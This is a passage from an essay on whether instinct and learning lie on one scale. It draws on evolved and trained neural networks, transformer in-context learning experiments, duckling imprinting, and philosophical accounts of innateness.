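More complicated programs can be just as fixed. The version of Stockfish that lost to AlphaZero judged positions by adding up scores for features that experts had chosen, such as the safety of the king. It also used a book of openings and a table of perfect moves for positions with few pieces left. Its programmers had set some of the scores by automatic tuning, so data had influenced it before its release. After that, it could lose a thousand games without playing the next one differently. (Later versions use a neural network to judge positions.)

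Adam Gaier and David Ha produced something closer to an animal's instinct in *Weight Agnostic Neural Networks* (2019). They wanted networks whose wiring let them do a task without any training of the weights. Their program started with very simple networks and made random changes, such as adding a neuron or a connection. It tested each network several times, giving all the connections the same weight and changing that weight between tests. It then made further changes to the networks that had few connections and did well on average.

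One task was to swing a pole upright on a moving cart and balance it there. The table gives average scores for the evolved network and for one with a standard design:

| Weights | Evolved wiring | Standard wiring |
|---|---|---|
| A different random value for each connection | 57 | 21 |
| One random value for all connections | 515 | 7 |
| The best single value for all connections | 723 | 8 |
| Each weight trained separately | 932 | 918 |

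The evolved wiring got more than half of its fully trained score when all its connections shared one random weight. But it nearly always failed when each connection had its own random weight, so it can work without training, but not with just any set of weights.

These programs are clear counterexamples to the claim that pure instinct can't exist in machines. But Turney made a narrower claim, about the more complex applications of machine learning, and neither a thermostat nor an old version of Stockfish uses machine learning. This restriction avoids the counterexamples, but it also makes the part about pure instinct nearly true by definition, since a program that ignored all data would hardly count as machine learning.

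Gaier and Ha's networks are harder to dismiss, because a learning program designed them but the finished networks learn nothing. Many trained networks also stop learning once their training ends. AlphaZero's weights, for example, did not change during its match with Stockfish. Whether such a network is an example of learning or of instinct depends on whether its training counts as part of its own life.

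### Training as both evolution and learning

Zador argues that training an artificial neural network combines two processes that are separate in animals. Evolution shapes the genome over many generations, in what he calls an outer loop, and each animal then learns during its own life, in an inner loop. Both extract regular patterns from the world. Training a network from random weights has to supply both what an animal would inherit and what it would learn. Zador suggests that "supervised evolution" would be about as accurate a name for the usual kind of training as "supervised learning".

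This changes what we can conclude from the amount of data a network needs. A child who learns to recognise giraffes from a few pictures does so with a visual system shaped by hundreds of millions of years of selection. The network's millions of pictures have to make up for the lack of that history as well as teach it what giraffes look like. The comparison with chicks has the same problem, because the networks began with random weights. That makes their success more impressive and their failure with new backgrounds less surprising.

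Marcus objects to calling evolution a form of learning. If every change over time counts, he writes, we might as well say that rock formations learn. His objection is fair as a point about the word "learning", and defining learning as a change in an individual already excludes evolution. But that definition doesn't specify when a network's individual life begins. Evolution can also pass on only what fits in a small genome, while engineers can copy all of a network's weights, so neither half of the comparison is exact.

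Wang (2020), in *Meta-learning in natural and artificial intelligence*, describes learning at more than two levels. Evolution supplies general biases, and a lifetime of experience adds knowledge about kinds of task, which allows quick adaptation to a particular task, such as a new video game. In Wang's scheme, knowledge learned at one level acts as a bias at the next, faster level.

Large language models have a fairly clear boundary between training and use. Training adjusts their weights, which then stay fixed in ordinary use. A model can still adapt to the prompt, the text it receives from a user. If the prompt gives three English words with their translations into an invented language, the model can use them in its answer, but its weights don't change. Researchers call this in-context learning, and distinguish it from in-weights learning, which stores knowledge in the weights.

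### Weights or prompt

Ku, Griffiths and Chan (2025), in *An Evolutionary Perspective on Modes of Learning in Transformers*, treat in-weights learning as the counterpart of evolution and in-context learning as that of plasticity. A transformer with fixed weights gives different answers to different prompts, just as the water fleas' genes produce armour only when there are signs of predators. Ku and colleagues tested whether stability and reliable cues affect small transformers as biologists expect them to affect animals.

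In one task, the transformer had to predict a point on a wave, $f_t(x) = A_t\sin(x+\phi_t)$, from ten example points in the prompt. The researchers made the cues less reliable by adding random noise to the examples. They controlled stability by how much the wave's height $A_t$ and position $\phi_t$ changed from one training step to the next:

$$\theta_t = \alpha\,\theta_{t-1} + (1-\alpha)\,\tilde\theta_t$$

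where $\theta_t$ stands for the height and position together and $\tilde\theta_t$ is a new random draw. With $\alpha = 0$ every step brings an unrelated wave, and with $\alpha = 1$ the wave never changes.

The other task used pictures of 1,623 handwritten characters from many alphabets. Each character had a hidden label, 0 or 1. The prompt showed two characters, each with a label, and then a new picture of one of them, and the transformer had to give that character's label. It could copy the label from the prompt or use the one it had learned in training. Each label in the prompt was correct with probability $\rho$, the reliability of the cues. Each character's true label stayed the same from one step to the next with probability $\gamma$, which gave a stability of $\alpha = 2\gamma - 1$.

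To find out which source a transformer relied on, the researchers gave it prompts that contradicted its training. They measured its error $E_{\rm ICL}$ against the answer that the prompt implied and its error $E_{\rm IWL}$ against the answer that was currently correct in training, and calculated

$$S_{\rm ICL} = \frac{E_{\rm IWL}}{E_{\rm ICL}+E_{\rm IWL}}$$

If the errors are 0.1 and 0.9, the score is 0.9, and the transformer is relying mostly on the prompt. A score near 0 means that it ignores the prompt and answers from its weights. The score is close to a measure of bias strength in Turney's sense, with the scale reversed. Scores near 0.5 are harder to interpret, because a transformer that was equally wrong about both answers would also score 0.5.

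For each task, the researchers tried 132 combinations of environmental stability and cue reliability, with three training runs of 50,000 steps for each. By the end, transformers trained in stable environments relied on their weights, and those in changeable environments with reliable cues relied on the prompt. These results match Stephens's theory and the selection experiments on fruit flies.

In the character task, stability had to be very high before it mattered much. When $\alpha$ was below 0.95, the reliability of the prompt largely determined which source the transformer used. A rough calculation suggests that this was because remembered labels were too often out of date. Each training step included 128 questions, so a given character came up about once every 13 steps. A label remembered from 13 steps earlier is still correct about 76% of the time with $\alpha = 0.95$, compared with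 about 94% with $\alpha = 0.99$.

The wave task is a less clean test of stability than the character task, because a higher $\alpha$ also makes the waves more alike. The formula averages each new draw with the old values, so at $\alpha = 0.8$ the height and position eventually vary only a third as much as at $\alpha = 0$. A transformer could then do fairly well by storing one average wave, even if it never adapted to the changes. The character task doesn't have this problem, since about half the labels are 1 at any level of stability, and it gave the same general result.

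### Shifts during training

The transformers often changed which source they relied on, the prompt or their weights, as training went on. In the character task with labels that never changed, they relied on the prompt at first and gradually came to rely on their weights. Ku and colleagues compare this shift to genetic assimilation in Waddington's flies. In the wave task at $\alpha = 0.8$, the transformers instead answered from their weights early on and learned to use the prompt later, especially when the examples contained little noise.

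Ku and colleagues explain the difference by how hard each method is to learn. Memorising labels for 1,623 characters takes a long time, while copying a label from a matching picture is simple. In the wave task, storing one typical curve is easy, but learning a procedure for fitting a new curve to ten points is hard. To check this explanation, they trained transformers in environments where only the prompt or only the weights were useful, and added up the errors over training. As they had predicted, the total was lower for the prompt in the character task and for the weights in the wave task.

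They then made memorising easier by cutting the number of characters from 1,623 to 100, with stability at 0.999 and prompt labels correct 95% of the time. The transformers now started by relying on their weights, which is good evidence that ease of learning determines which method comes first.

Later in training, though, these transformers switched to relying on the prompt. Ease of learning doesn't explain this, and neither does accuracy, because with only 100 characters an up-to-date memory would have been right more often than the prompt. The training schedule may be responsible. Each label changed about 25 times over the 50,000 steps, while the adjustments to the weights kept shrinking, so the stored labels may have fallen out of date. If so, how much a transformer ends up relying on its weights or on the prompt depends partly on how fast its weights can still change, as well as on its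 environment.

### When the cues are perfect

When the labels in the prompt were always correct, transformers in the character task kept a strong preference for the prompt even if the labels never changed. In this one case, the results differed from what biologists usually predict, which is that evolution will remove plasticity in a completely stable environment because maintaining the ability to respond to cues uses resources.

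Ku and colleagues suggest that using the prompt may have almost no downside for a transformer, or that memorising all the labels may be too hard to be worthwhile. Both explanations are plausible. A transformer processes its whole prompt whether or not it uses the information, and nothing in this training penalised it for using it. Once it could copy the right answer every time, it made almost no errors, which left little for training to correct.

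Turney's simulation would give the same result if learning never produced errors, because selection would then not favour replacing learning with instinct, however stable the environment. The exception therefore fits the general theory once we account for the disadvantages of learning, and it suggests that stability alone does not turn learned behaviour into instinct.

The experiment used small transformers and artificial tasks, and Ku and colleagues don't claim that weights and prompts work the same way as genes and brains. They also leave open whether transformers show a counterpart to the Baldwin effect, in which early use of the prompt would help a transformer store harder knowledge in its weights later. Even a transformer that relies entirely on the prompt still uses its weights, because it had to learn during training to find the matching picture and copy the label.

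## Whether one scale is enough

A transformer that copies labels from its prompt can give any answer, but it always finds the answer in the same way because its weights don't change. It therefore has no position on a single scale unless the different ways in which behaviour can be fixed usually occur together, and Turney gives no evidence that they do.

### Five properties of one duckling

A scale from learning to instinct combines at least five properties. These properties do not all fall at the same point on the scale in imprinting, the rapid learning by which a young duck or goose comes to treat something as its mother.

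| Property | Behaviour is closer to instinct if | Imprinting |
|---|---|---|
| Strength of bias | it takes a lot of evidence to change it | Weak at first, strong afterwards |
| Breadth of what can be learned | few outcomes are possible | Broad: a duck, a person, a pair of boots, a moving ball |
| Timing | it appears, or stops changing, at a set age | Mostly within the first few days |
| Robustness | different environments produce the same outcome | The bird nearly always follows something, but what it follows depends on what is there |
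| Source of information | the information came from ancestors | Ancestors supply the following and its timing, experience supplies the object |

Eckhard Hess found that mallard ducklings imprint most readily 13 to 16 hours after hatching, and a few minutes with a moving object can be enough. The result is then hard to reverse. Mameli and Bateson (2006), in *Innateness and the sciences*, explain that evolution has protected a bird's ability to recognise its parents against later experience, even though the bird had to learn it. (The protection isn't complete. In 1967 Eric Salzen and Cornelius Meyer reported that chicks switched to a second coloured ball after several days with it and without the first.)

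Suppose a duckling starts with even odds between a duck and a ball, and each minute with one doubles the odds in its favour. Ten minutes with the duck bring the odds to 1,024 to 1. If every minute counted equally, ten minutes with the ball would bring them back to even. But suppose the sensitive period has ended by then, and each minute changes the odds by only 1%. Ten minutes with the ball would then leave the odds at about 927 to 1, and getting back to even would take nearly 12 hours in all.

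The duckling resists the ball because of its own experience of the duck. Turney's scale puts bias and data at opposite ends, but here old data act as a bias against new data.

Turney could reply that the duckling moves along the scale. The advice to start with a weak bias and strengthen it is meant for learning programs in general, and a duckling does something similar in a day or two. But then a position on the scale describes only a moment in an animal's life, and the same behaviour can move from near one end to near the other within days. The reply also leaves out the breadth of what an animal can learn. A duckling that could imprint only on red or blue balls might be just as slow to change its attachment as one that could imprint on anything.

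### Does "innate" name one property?

Griffiths (2001), in *What is Innateness?*, argues that the concept of innateness is "irretrievably confused". He traces the concept to folk essentialism, the everyday belief that each kind of living thing has an inner nature that makes its members what they are. In later work, Griffiths and others proposed that people judge a trait to be innate if it seems unaffected by upbringing, typical of the species and useful for something. A trait can have one of these features without the others, so anyone who observes one and assumes the others may be badly wrong.

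Psychologists made mistakes of this kind a century ago. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Knight Dunlap's 1919 complaint about a writer who grouped various kinds of fighting as a "pugnacious instinct" and then concluded that war would always be necessary. Grouping behaviours by what they achieve does not show whether anyone can change them.

Griffiths recommends new, neutral terms for the separate notions. Turning two categories into a scale doesn't answer his objection, because a scale of innateness would still mix the same features. But "bias strength" is a fairly neutral term for one notion. Turney runs into difficulty only when he equates it with what people usually call instinct.

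The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Innateness and Contemporary Theories of Cognition* assumes that the concept of innateness is legitimate because so many influential researchers use it. Their use of it is weak evidence because, as Mameli and Bateson point out, if people are naturally inclined to think in terms of innateness, scientists may keep doing so even if the idea corresponds to nothing of interest.

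Mameli and Bateson examined 26 definitions of "innate". Some apply to every trait, such as "influenced by genes", and some apply to none, such as "determined by genes alone". They kept eight as scientifically useful, but these eight classify some traits differently. The table gives part of their comparison. In it, "protected" means that an evolved mechanism keeps the trait developing normally despite disturbances.

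| Trait | Appears at a particular stage of life | Development protected | Protected from later change | Typical of the species |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grooming in rats | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| A human baby's smile | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Fish-catching in ospreys | Yes | To some extent | No | Yes |
| A queen bee's reproductive behaviour | Yes | To some extent | Yes | No |
| The belief that water is a liquid | To some extent | Not really | Yes | Yes |
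| The belief that the Earth is round | No | No | No | No |

Only the first and last rows of the table fit a single scale. A baby's smile appears reliably in the fifth or sixth week, but social life then changes it a great deal. The belief about water is easy to alter while it forms and hard to change afterwards. Which of the two is closer to instinct therefore depends on the column. Mameli and Bateson chose their examples to show that the definitions disagree, so the table can't be used to estimate how often they do.

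They suggest finding out by counting how many of the useful properties each trait has. If most traits had either nearly all of them or hardly any, "innate" would be a reasonable name for the traits with nearly all. If every count were about equally common, they think biologists should give up the distinction.

Turney's scale requires that traits ranking higher on one property also tend to rank higher on the rest. Two separate groups of scores would instead favour the old division into instinct and learning. An even spread would look like a continuum, but it would not establish the scale, because traits with the same score might have nothing in common. There are 70 ways to have four properties out of eight, and two traits could each have four without sharing any. Mameli and Bateson wrote in 2006 that nobody had thoroughly investigated how these properties correlate.

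### Choosing one property

A philosopher can avoid the problem by using "innate" for just one property. In *Innateness and Canalization*, Ariew (1996) picks canalisation, Waddington's term for development that reaches the same result despite disturbances. The more canalised a trait's development is, the more innate the trait, so this definition also produces a scale, with growing limbs near the top and learning French near the bottom. Ariew takes one example from Lorenz, who found that female mallards raised only among pintail ducks ignored pintail drakes but courted the first mallard drake they saw.

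Ariew prefers canalisation to the simpler test of raising animals with the same genes at, for example, several constant temperatures and seeing whether they turn out alike. That test compares averages across many animals, while innateness is supposed to be about how an individual develops. It can also miss the effects of temperature changes during growth.

This definition of innateness depends heavily on which disturbances count. Human limbs develop normally however much television the mother watches, but not if she takes the drug thalidomide at the wrong stage of pregnancy. Mameli and Bateson suggest counting only disturbances that some evolved mechanism guards against. Inherited diseases would then not count as innate, because no mechanism has evolved to ensure that they develop.

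Learning can also make an outcome robust, which is a more serious problem for anyone who wants one scale. Gross and Rey, in *Innateness*, discuss a person's belief that she has a nose, which she presumably learned but would have acquired almost anywhere. They also mention a canary that can get its song either by learning it or through hormones. Ariew's and Turney's scales are both reasonable, but they measure different things. Nearly every wild duckling follows its mother, so following her is close to instinct on Ariew's scale. The duckling's first choice of whom to follow is close to learning on Turney's scale, because a few minutes of data decide it.

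Richard Samuels proposes a sharp line instead of a scale. A psychologist can explain most beliefs and skills by describing how a person perceived, inferred or practised something. On Samuels's view, a trait is innate if no explanation of this kind exists even in principle, so that only biology or another science can explain its origin. *Innateness as Closed Process Invariance* (Mallon and Weinberg, 2006) calls this view primitivism.

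Samuels adds that the trait must result from normal development. Otherwise a personality change after a brain injury would count as innate, since the person didn't learn it. Ariew's later chapter, also called *Innateness*, describes a similar imaginary case in which people acquire a language without learning it, by taking a pill.

Mameli and Bateson object that the border between psychology and biology is partly a matter of convention. Some songbirds have to copy their species' song, while others produce it after hearing almost any song. Jerry Fodor would say that the second kind of bird doesn't acquire its song by a psychological process, because the sound merely triggers something already there. Many biologists who study behaviour would call both processes psychological. The difference between the birds is real, but Mameli and Bateson don't think anything important depends on which processes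 are labelled "psychological".

Samuels's test is still useful for the duckling. Psychology can explain why it follows a pair of boots, since those were what it saw, but not why ducklings learn such a thing at all, or why they do it in the first few days. These are separate facts about the same bird, and averaging them would not show that it is half innate.

*Nature and Nurture in Cognition* (Khalidi, 2002) makes the best philosophical case for a single scale, saying that the dichotomy between innate and acquired "must be replaced with a spectrum". Khalidi considers whether innateness varies in two separate ways. A belief might be more innate if it appears in more normal conditions, and also if a weaker stimulus can produce it. He argues that only the second matters. For example, some rats raised in the dark avoid a cliff the first time they can see, and this is good evidence of innateness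 because their upbringing was abnormal. He proposes measuring innateness by how much more information there is in the ability than in the experience that led to it.

Khalidi accepts that nobody can measure precisely how much an ability adds to experience, and that ordinary generalisations also go beyond their evidence. A person who has seen a hundred white swans and concludes that all swans are white has added something not in the data. Khalidi regards this as a difficulty, because such beliefs don't seem innate. Turney could welcome it, since every generalisation needs some bias and "weakly biased learning" is a fair description of this one. But Khalidi gets a single scale by discarding the other candidate scales, and he applies it only to mental abilities. His argument makes it reasonable to rank abilities by how much they add to experience, but it doesn't show that ranking them by timing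 or resistance to change would give the same order.

### Whether the claim is true by definition

Turney calls instinct "strongly biased learning" and learning "weakly biased learning". If every behaviour has some strength of bias, these names make it true by definition that the two differ only in degree, so no discovery about animals could count against the claim.

Describing instinct as strongly biased learning also stops making sense at the end of the scale. An individual with a bias strength of 1 "ignores the training data", as Turney puts it, so it isn't learning at all.

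That comparison also suggests a way to repair the claim. Speed is a useful scale that includes zero, and using it doesn't require us to say that a parked car is moving slowly. Turney could similarly drop the word "learning" and say only that behaviours differ in how far bias outweighs data. This claim could turn out to be false, for example if intermediate cases were rare or different measures of strength disagreed.

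Whether pure instinct is on the scale depends on how strength is measured. In Turney's model, the strength of a bias runs from 0 to 1, so pure instinct, at 1, is only slightly stronger than a bias of 0.99. But if strength is the amount of evidence needed to overcome a bias, pure instinct is infinitely strong. Evolution could then keep strengthening a bias without ever reaching pure instinct. Getting there would take a different kind of change, such as removing the connection that carries the data. In practice, the difference hardly matters once a bias is so strong that no animal lives long enough to overcome it.

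### Small steps

Turney's main reason for preferring a scale is that evolution could then turn learning into instinct, or the reverse, by small steps.

A population can move gradually along the scale only if each small step is possible and doesn't leave the animal much worse off. A continuous scale guarantees only that the steps are possible. In Lange and Sprekeler's slot-machine problem, for example, a population moving gradually towards instinct would have had to pass through a dip in fitness.

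Turney's own experiments show how unequal equal steps can be. In the runs with a fixed strength, an individual with random guesses has the following chance of getting all 32 cases right, ignoring noise:

| Bias strength | Chance of a perfect score | Expected wait in a population of 1,000 | First perfect score in Turney's runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 1 in 72 | Under one generation | Generation 1 |
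| 0.5 | 1 in 10,000 | 10 generations | Generations 4 to 10 |
| 0.75 | 1 in 3.4 million | 3,400 generations | Generation 43 (twice) and generation 6,282 |

In the slowest run, at 1% noise, nothing happened for more than 6,000 generations, and then average fitness passed 0.5 within another 161 generations. The strength was the same throughout. The jump came from the rule that getting one answer wrong out of 32 is as bad as getting all 32 wrong, so a smooth scale of bias doesn't produce smooth evolution if success is all or nothing.

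A trait can also change abruptly while its underlying causes change gradually. Ariew describes another of Waddington's experiments, in which ether vapour made some fruit fly embryos develop a second thorax. After about 20 generations of selection, some flies grew one without ether. Suppose a fly grows a second thorax whenever its inherited susceptibility and the effect of the ether add up to more than a fixed amount. Selection could then raise susceptibility gradually, even though every fly either had a second thorax or didn't.

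A dip in fitness is a problem for Turney's argument, but thresholds of this kind are not. A population can cross a dip through a large mutation or by chance, but a continuous scale doesn't make that easier. The mice that learned not to run from a looming shadow are better evidence that Turney's route is possible, though only experiments on other circuits can show how common it is.

### Fixed at one level, open at another

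Even if evolution can move easily along the scale, a single animal may be at both ends of it, because it can inherit a rigid rule for learning while what it learns is not fixed in advance. Miconi (2023), in *Learning to acquire novel cognitive tasks with evolution, plasticity and meta-meta-learning*, built networks in which the learning rule and what is learned are easy to tell apart.

Each network had 70 artificial neurons. The strength of the connection between neurons $i$ and $j$ at time $t$ was

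$$w_{ij}(t) = W_{ij} + \Pi_{ij}\,P_{ij}(t)$$

Each connection had an inherited weight, $W_{ij}$, and an inherited setting, $\Pi_{ij}$, for how much learning could affect it. Both stayed the same for life. $P_{ij}$ started at zero and changed after each trial, depending on how wrong the network's answer had been.

In each trial, a network saw two signals in turn, each either 0 or 1, and had to answer 0 or 1. There are four possible pairs of signals and so $2^4 = 16$ possible tasks. A lifetime consisted of 400 trials of one task, and simulated evolution favoured inherited values that led to good answers in the last 100. Miconi excluded the task of judging whether the two signals were the same from evolution. Miconi also excluded the opposite task, judging whether they differed, because a network that had evolved to do one could do the other by reversing its answers.

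After 1,000 generations, the networks could learn the missing task within a lifetime. Networks with random inherited weights and the same ability to change their connections hardly improved. When Miconi repeated the experiment with $P_{ij}$ switched off, the networks failed both at the tasks they had evolved on and at a new task easier than the original. Success therefore needed both inheritance and learning.

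Experience cannot alter the inherited part of these networks, so it is as rigid as any instinct. Yet it doesn't favour a particular answer to the new task, which none of their ancestors had encountered. In one typical run, the inherited weights ranged from −1.60 to 1.77, while the values of $P_{ij}$ stayed between −0.11 and 0.11. A scale that compared the size of the two contributions would place this network near the instinct end, even though its ability to do the new task came from learning.

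In Miconi's networks, evolving the fixed part made learning possible, and a young sparrow's inherited template for song probably has a similar effect. If instinct and learning were opposite ends of one scale, more of one should mean less of the other. Miconi sums up Wang's account of how levels relate as "one level's innateness is another level's learning".

The tasks were very simple, and Miconi concedes that they come closer to learning to memorise than to learning to learn. Miconi also designed the basic rule for changing connections, and evolution only adjusted how strongly that rule applied to each one. But one system that is rigid at one level and flexible at another is enough for the argument, and these networks are clearly such a system.

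A defender of the scale could give each level a separate scale. A duckling would then have a weak bias about which object to follow and a strong one about when to learn. This would naturally extend the separate strengths in Turney's model, but it gives up the idea that one number can measure how instinctive the duckling's behaviour is. Even the bias about when to learn needn't be completely rigid. Chicks kept in the dark can still imprint at an age when other chicks no longer do, so experience helps determine when the period for learning ends.
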